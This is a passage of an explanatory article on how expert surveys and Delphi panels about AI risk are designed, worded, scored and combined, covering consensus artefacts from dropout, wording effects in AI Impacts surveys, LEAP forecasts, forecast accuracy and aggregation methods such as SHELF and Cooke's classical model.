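The panels differ only in that seven people chose 4 instead of 5. The study also describes the rule inconsistently. The main text requires more than 60% on the median, a supplement requires more than 50%, and the notes to the charts mention only the 90% condition. Panel B would pass under either of the looser versions.

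The panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. Part of this pattern results from how medians work. A median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") is possible only if more than half the panel chose 5, so those ratings are already close to meeting the 60% condition. A median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable") can come from 40 ones, 20 threes and 40 fives, so few of the panel may have chosen the median rating.

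The responsibility ratings also combine whether an organisation ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator with a clear duty but no technical staff could reasonably receive either a 5 or a 2.

Experts also rated 14 economic sectors and considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), by other researchers, compares such results with the risks and sectors that federal AI governance documents cover, to find possible gaps.

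Some uses of Delphi results go beyond what the panel's answers support. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study team's own summary, says experts "point to three implications", one of which is that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The researchers drew these implications themselves. Some panellists made similar points in their comments, but the survey did not ask which policies would work or which ones governments should adopt.

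### What weakens the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues discuss many of the study's weaknesses, including two mentioned earlier: 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and experts who rate only their own areas may be unusually worried about them. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be more worried than those who do not. The panellists were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and other research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities for AI catastrophes, though partly because they define catastrophe more strictly.

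Severity is hard to compare across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, but their scale puts it at the same level as more than one million. The financial scale also has a gap. In a pilot with six experts, the researchers learned that their original $10 billion threshold for catastrophe was too low because some AI risks already cost more than that in a year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for catastrophe.

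A panellist also asked whether experts should count all the harm AI causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, the formula may not leave them worse off. Experts who counted harm differently would have given different probabilities even if they agreed on every fact.

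The scale does not cover harm to AI systems themselves, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of the main charts and warn readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

### The European policy Delphi

For *Governing rapid technological change*, researchers led by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki invited 203 specialists in spring 2024 to map disagreements about how Europe should govern AI. Twenty-nine took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, but only 12 answered both.

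In the first round, panellists rated how likely and how desirable various developments were. Of 21 panellists, 18 considered robust global AI governance by the end of the decade desirable, but only six of 22 thought it likely. The panel also considered new forms of citizen participation more desirable than likely. Eighteen of 22 expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up.

The second round covered policy options. Four-fifths of the panel opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, though only one respondent in that round worked in industry. To keep the EU's AI rules up to date, panellists considered it most important to fund the authorities that enforce them.

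Panellists were divided on three other questions:

- **Computing power.** Eleven of 19 agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and infrastructure needed to develop AI, four disagreed and four were neutral.
- **The "Brussels effect".** This is the idea that EU rules spread abroad because companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, close to neutral.
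- **International cooperation.** The panel leaned against making the safety of the most advanced AI systems its main focus, with an average of 2.68, but answers varied widely.

The written comments showed that panellists who gave AI similar risk scores were worried about different things, some about harm to society in the next few years and others about human survival in the long run. A conventional Delphi that reported only the scores might have counted them as agreeing.

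The study's measure of consensus is much looser than the one Saeri and colleagues used. It adds the shares of the two most popular neighbouring answers and counts more than 80% as high consensus, more than 70% as medium and more than 60% as low. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large AI models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus even though half of those people took no position. The panel was also so small that the statement on computing power, which fell just short of low consensus, would have reached it with one more person in favour.

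Differences were also small when 21 panellists ranked five priorities. Each priority's ranks would have added up to 63 if the panel had no overall preference, and the actual totals ran from 59 for the top priority to 66 for citizen participation, which came last. The researchers suggest that experts favour technical measures when they have to choose, but these totals are weak evidence for that.

The researchers departed from the usual procedure by letting new people join for the second round and by referring only to general findings from the first round instead of sending back the full results. This brought in more views and reduced the pressure to conform. But nobody could revise an earlier answer, so the study can't show whether any argument changed a panellist's mind.

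### Learning, conformity or dropout

Critics of the Delphi method have long argued that it can produce artificial agreement. In *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the method, Sackman complained of "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that anonymous panellists may still treat confidence as a sign of status and give in to the majority.

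As in a meeting, moving towards the majority can be reasonable, but readers may then mistake the final agreement for 100 independent opinions. In early experiments using questions with known answers, how far people moved depended on both their distance from the group's median and their distance from the truth. Researchers can't measure distance from the truth for questions about AI catastrophes, because the answers aren't known.

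Some Delphi designs make it easier to conform than to disagree. In *Swedish experts' understanding of active aging from a culturally sensitive perspective*, panellists saw the average rating, and the organisers particularly encouraged those whose ratings differed from it to explain why. A busy panellist could avoid the extra work by moving to the average. Asking everyone for reasons would be fairer.

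Agreement can also rise because experts drop out. In Panel B above, 55 experts rated hospitals 5, 37 rated them 4 and eight rated them 3, so the panel did not reach consensus. If 12 of those who chose 4 drop out, 55 of the remaining 88 (62.5%) chose the median and 91% are within one point of it. The panel now meets both conditions, although nobody has changed their mind. It would also meet them if everyone stayed and six people moved from 4 to 5, whether a good argument or the majority persuaded them. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the final ratings.

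Losing 12% of a Delphi panel is common. *Individuals vs. BARD*, an experiment on group reasoning, cites earlier Delphi studies that lost about 15%, 30% or 50% of their panels by the second round. In *Establishing consensus on key public health indicators*, the panel shrank from 14 people in the second round to eight in the third, while the number of agreed indicators rose from 43 to 45 out of 87. According to the review of medical Delphi studies, people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, which would make the final agreement look stronger than it was.

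Organisers can check whether people who left held different views from those who stayed by comparing their earlier answers. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* plots each participant's average first-round score by whether they completed the second round. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* reports a statistical test, which found no significant difference in first-round scores between the 38 of 74 panellists who returned and those who did not. That is reassuring, but with groups this small the test could have missed a moderate difference.

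Researchers can also look at the first-round answers of only the panellists who finished. If these panellists already agreed at that point, the apparent growth in consensus came from others dropping out. If they agreed only later, they must have revised their answers, and the next question is why. Counting the revisions also helps. In *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia*, the spread of ratings narrowed for 21 of 23 items, yet 31 of 39 panellists had a median change of zero, meaning that they left at least half their ratings unchanged.

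Organisers can ask people why they changed their answers. The *Protocol for the development of the STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* guideline required an explanation from anyone who moved an item into or out of the "critical" category. An answer such as "I had not realised that nurses click past the alerts" suggests learning, while "most of the others gave it a 5" suggests conformity. People may not know or admit what influenced them, so a stronger test would be to show half the panel only the ratings and the other half both the ratings and the reasons. If both halves moved equally far towards the median, the reasons probably had little effect.

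In the 272-expert study, 58 people (21%) did not complete all the rounds. The published results do not compare their answers with those of the people who finished, or analyze who revised their ratings and why. Two features of the design make the final answers harder to interpret. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. For at least one risk, experts also saw an AI-generated summary above their colleagues' comments. It included the statement that "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic measures would be enough, which described the majority's view as much as it summarized arguments.

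Still, some panellists clearly read the comments and refused to follow them. One was surprised that so few colleagues saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts and recreation, and pointed to a news report about chatbots and minors. The objection also matters less for the probabilities of catastrophe, on which Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply, than for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, on which they claimed a consensus. Their data are online, so if the files include each person's answers from every round, others can check how much of that consensus existed at the start.

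## How wording affects expert forecasts, and how accurate they have been

Anonymous rounds can correct an expert who has overlooked a fact, but they can't fix a question that panellists interpret differently. Even experts who understand a question the same way may give very different answers when researchers change its wording or format.

### Writing a question that can be scored

Suppose the health ministry asks, "Will AI agents soon cause serious harm in hospitals?" Two experts might both answer 70%, one thinking of a death within a year and the other of billing errors by 2035. Nobody could later show that either was wrong. It would be better to ask, "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, the national medicines regulator will publish a report attributing a patient's death to an order placed by an AI agent?" This question defines the event, sets a date, names the source that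 will settle the answer and asks for a single probability.

A precise definition can exclude events that seem to fit. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute could have avoided the problem by also asking about restrictions on access after release.

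A forecasting question can also rely on a poor measure of what it asks about. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four previous leaders had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The experts were too cautious, but the scores exaggerate the jump because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

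Forecasters can estimate a quantity by giving several points on a range instead of a single number. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert gave a middle estimate of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the true figure will be at least 9%. The researchers also showed panellists a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4%. Anyone who forecast by multiplying the starting figure would therefore have begun from about half the later figure.

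People often make their ranges too narrow. Carlini asked people for 90% confidence intervals on how well the best AI system would rank in a programming contest (*Forecasting AI 2025 update*). If the forecasters were well calibrated, about 90% of their intervals would contain the result. Carlini could tell before the contest that fewer would, because every possible result fell outside at least half of the intervals.

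### How wording moves answers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed published machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the team looked for everyone who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a completed survey and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitations to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. They checked for non-response bias and found no signs of it large enough to matter much, although the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

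Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of some questions. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

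The two versions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought machines would take over late, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the group that considered tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible.

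A headline that AI researchers expected human-level machines by 2047 therefore reported only half of the result. AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions and found that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This summarises the responses more fairly, but it doesn't show which of the two inconsistent answers is closer to the truth.

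The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

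Answers about extinction were also inconsistent. Respondents who estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The medians were the same in 2022. The second estimate was probably higher because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

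Question format can greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. In a study reported in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues cite a similar gap in the same study's estimates of existential risk from AI.

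The institute changed the format and the examples together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gap. Among readers who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the study, one suspected that the many low-probability examples mattered most, while another expected the odds format to have an effect even with few examples. Researchers could separate the two effects by using four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, and showing the examples to one group in each pair.

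Most people probably have no settled figure for the chance of extinction before a researcher asks, so neither answer is a good measure of what the public believes. AI researchers may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents have more quantitative training, and that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. But whether AI researchers are less easily swayed will remain a guess until someone repeats the experiment with them.

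### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most expert surveys record opinion once, but the Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes the 339 experts described earlier, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median alone.

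Repeating a question lets researchers see whether the same people change their minds. In Wave 8 of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

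Wave 8 also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. A footnote in the institute's summary has a stricter definition that requires AI to beat the best humans, so the forecast date is hard to compare with those from other surveys.

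The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute then asked when this would happen if it does, and the median answer was 2050. An expert who gave both of these answers would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Such an expert would reach an overall probability of 50% some years later. Reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

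Panellists also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The best score was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR had reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

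In Wave 9, the survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's 35%. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030, a slow one in which AI becomes a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

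| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because experts may have assumed that a world with rapid progress would also have weak regulation or fierce competition between states, and those conditions could remain dangerous if progress slowed.

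Such conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because at most one of the two conditions will be met. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### The dispute over the scenario question

In the panel's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at that time, that each description best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. In the original paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

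A critic objected online that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" sees no chance that most of them will choose it.

An average over several possible futures does not solve the problem. Suppose an expert sees an even chance of dramatic and modest progress. After dramatic progress, 70% of the panel would choose "rapid", and after modest progress, 10% would. The expert's expected share is

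0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%,

but the expert sees a 50% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The two figures would be certain to match only if the expert expected the panel to be unanimous in both cases. The institute did not ask for the probabilities behind each predicted share, so nobody can recover them from the answers.

One of the paper's authors defended the method, arguing that people will disagree about what counts as rapid progress and that a future vote by the panel gives researchers an outcome they can use to score and reward forecasts. The author also thought the results could still be expressed as probabilities if the report made clear that they referred to the scenario that "best matches" reality.

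By early December 2025, after more criticism from a commentator who writes as titotal, the institute had gone further and changed the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists "will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to the notes on the dispute. Titotal was right about the arithmetic, and the corrected sentence matches the question that panellists answered.

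The critic had also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less progress had no lower option. The author replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought this scenario had already arrived. This answers the complaint about the missing option, but it also shows that respondents understood the description very differently.

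The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because respondents estimate the chance that more than half the panel will agree on something. The outcome still depends on who is on the panel when it votes.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides one of the more systematic records of forecast accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

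Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
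| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would score 0.84. Both scores are poor, and one question is not enough to judge which group to trust.

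Superforecasters were less accurate than experts in the relevant field on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated at least one technology, direct air capture. Superforecasters expected it to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did much better than a sample of the educated public but did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is one reason researchers pool estimates.

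More recent evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

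Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and made some of the same mistakes. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points, although a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

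Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several concern the same rapid improvement in language models. The review does include forecasts that erred the other way, such as Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which looks too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been about right overall on 32 milestones.

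Forecasters who accurately predict benchmark results or the rise of AI agents may not be as accurate about politics, including how governments will respond to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed the well-known scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

### What one outcome can show

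In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solves one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

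This outcome is compatible with forecasts of 30% or 90% as well as 60%, so it does not show that 60% was the right probability. It does provide some evidence about which forecasters to trust. A quarter of the panel gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. A forecaster at 81% gave the event 2.7 times the probability that one at 30% did. A reader who had trusted these two forecasters equally should now place about 73% of that trust in the one at 81%.

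The timing of the solution is more informative than the fact that AI found one. If an expert had spread the 60% evenly, giving AI the same chance each year of solving a problem if it had not yet solved any, that chance would have been about 6% a year. The solution came about a year after the forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so this alone does not prove poor calibration, but it adds to the other evidence that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

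Testing calibration takes many outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 60% chance each, between 40% and 80% of them will happen about nine times in ten. With 100 events, that range narrows to between 52% and 68%. The events also need to be unrelated. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the tournament gives about 3 in 100,000, which would be strong evidence of poor calibration if the results were independent. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

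Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are much harder to check. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This did not help researchers who had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

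More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question has a clear date and source for resolving it, but the source is one person's opinion.

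## Combining the estimates of several experts

When experts disagree about a probability, researchers usually combine the answers into one figure, and their choice of rule can change the result severalfold. Suppose a health ministry asks three experts for the chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a national hospital network within two years, and they answer 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 6.6%.

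### Rules for combining probabilities

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667, and their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

∛(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.667) = 0.0708.

Odds of 0.0708 correspond to a probability of 0.0708 / 1.0708, or 6.6%. When one expert changes their answer, the combined estimate also changes by very different amounts depending on the rule.

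| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32.0% | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean makes sense if the ministry thinks that one expert understands the threat correctly but has no idea which one. Each of the three estimates then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall risk is their average, 15.3%. But a single high estimate can dominate the mean, and here the 40% estimate accounts for more than 13 of the 15.3 percentage points.

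The median is easier to defend if some answers may be mistakes, such as a misread question or a misplaced decimal point. It is a poor choice if an expert with an unusual answer knows something the others don't, because a median of 5% would stay at 5% whether that expert said 40% or 90%.

The geometric mean of odds works well when each expert has weighed several pieces of evidence that multiply the odds. It treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to a rise from 10% to 18%, since both roughly double the odds. But very low answers pull it down sharply, and even one answer of 0% makes the combined estimate 0%.

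Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, give the general form of two of these rules, in which each expert *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and the weights add up to 1:

- **Linear pool:** *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ
- **Logarithmic pool:** *p* = (1/*Z*) Π *p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ, where *Z* makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1

With equal weights, the linear pool is the mean of the experts' probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the equally weighted logarithmic pool has odds equal to the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

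Researchers should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see any of them. If the ministry has promised to act on any risk above 10%, it must act under the mean of the original answers but not under the other two rules. An analyst who has already seen the estimates may favour the rule that gives the result they expected, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the individual estimates as well lets readers check how much the result depends on the rule.

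### Combining ranges

Many studies ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, but averaging the ends of the ranges can be very misleading. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts who are each 90% sure of their range, which is 0 to 1 for the first and 10 to 11 for the second. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the full probability distributions is better because it keeps about half the combined probability near each expert's range.

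The difference also affects best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The actual number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

Across 570 such questions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions and taking the median of the result. Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% reduction in error, but the reduction is about 32% (1 − 1/1.46). That is still a good reason to ask experts for ranges, even when the ministry wants only one number.

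### IDEA and SHELF

A formula for combining estimates cannot help if the experts have misunderstood the question or not heard the relevant facts. Structured protocols therefore set out how experts should think about the question and discuss it before anyone combines their answers.

IDEA, the protocol behind several recent studies of AI risk, is a modified Delphi with two rounds of private estimates:

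1. **Investigate.** Experts clarify what the question means, study the evidence and estimate the answer alone.
2. **Discuss.** They see how their estimates compare with the others' and discuss the differences with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), the protocol combines the most valuable steps of earlier protocols. For each quantity, experts usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting them choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. But a range given with 60% confidence isn't equivalent to the same range given with 90% confidence, so researchers must account for confidence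 levels when they combine the answers.

The discussion in SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is meant to produce agreement, unlike the discussion in IDEA. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. A facilitator first trains the experts in probability with a practice problem. The experts then declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers. The group compares the curves, discusses why they differ and tries to agree on a single distribution.

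Experts with opposing views may never reach the same belief, so in SHELF the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Someone who thinks the hospital risk is 1% can accept that such an observer would say 8%, without giving up their own view. The facilitator then tells the group what the agreed distribution implies, for example a one-in-ten chance of a value above 20%, and the experts adjust the distribution if that seems wrong.

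SHELF produces a result that the experts have examined and accepted, which a formula may not. However, it has the problems of group discussion described earlier. Williams and colleagues suggest that a group that remains split may be more comfortable producing two distributions, which at least shows readers the disagreement.

Williams and colleagues compared three methods, SHELF, equal weighting and Cooke's classical model, while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This was a single elicitation, so it does not show that SHELF would do best elsewhere.

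### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer the study's main questions as well as test questions from their field, whose true answers the researchers know or will soon learn. In the hospital study, the researchers might ask, just before the official figure comes out, how many hospitals reported a ransomware attack last quarter.

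For each question, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer will fall in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time and in each of the two outer intervals 5% of the time. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the scores.

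**The calibration score** compares these expected shares, *p*ₖ, with the shares *s*ₖ of true answers that actually fell in each interval. With *N* test questions, it is

*C* = Pr(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In words, *C* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

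**The information score** rewards narrow ranges. For each question, researchers take the smallest span that covers the true answer and every expert's percentiles, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that span taken up by interval *k*, then

*I* = the average over all questions of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ).

An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* is at or above a cut-off, and zero if it is below. Researchers choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions.

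Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. The first gives cautious ranges with an information score of 1, and the second gives narrower ranges with a score of 2.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected if well calibrated** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| **First expert** | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
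| **Second expert** | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.012 |

The second expert's ranges missed eight of the 20 answers, when about two misses would be normal. This expert is twice as informative as the first but has a calibration score more than a hundred times lower, so the first expert gets nearly 99% of the weight, or all of it if the cut-off is above 0.006.

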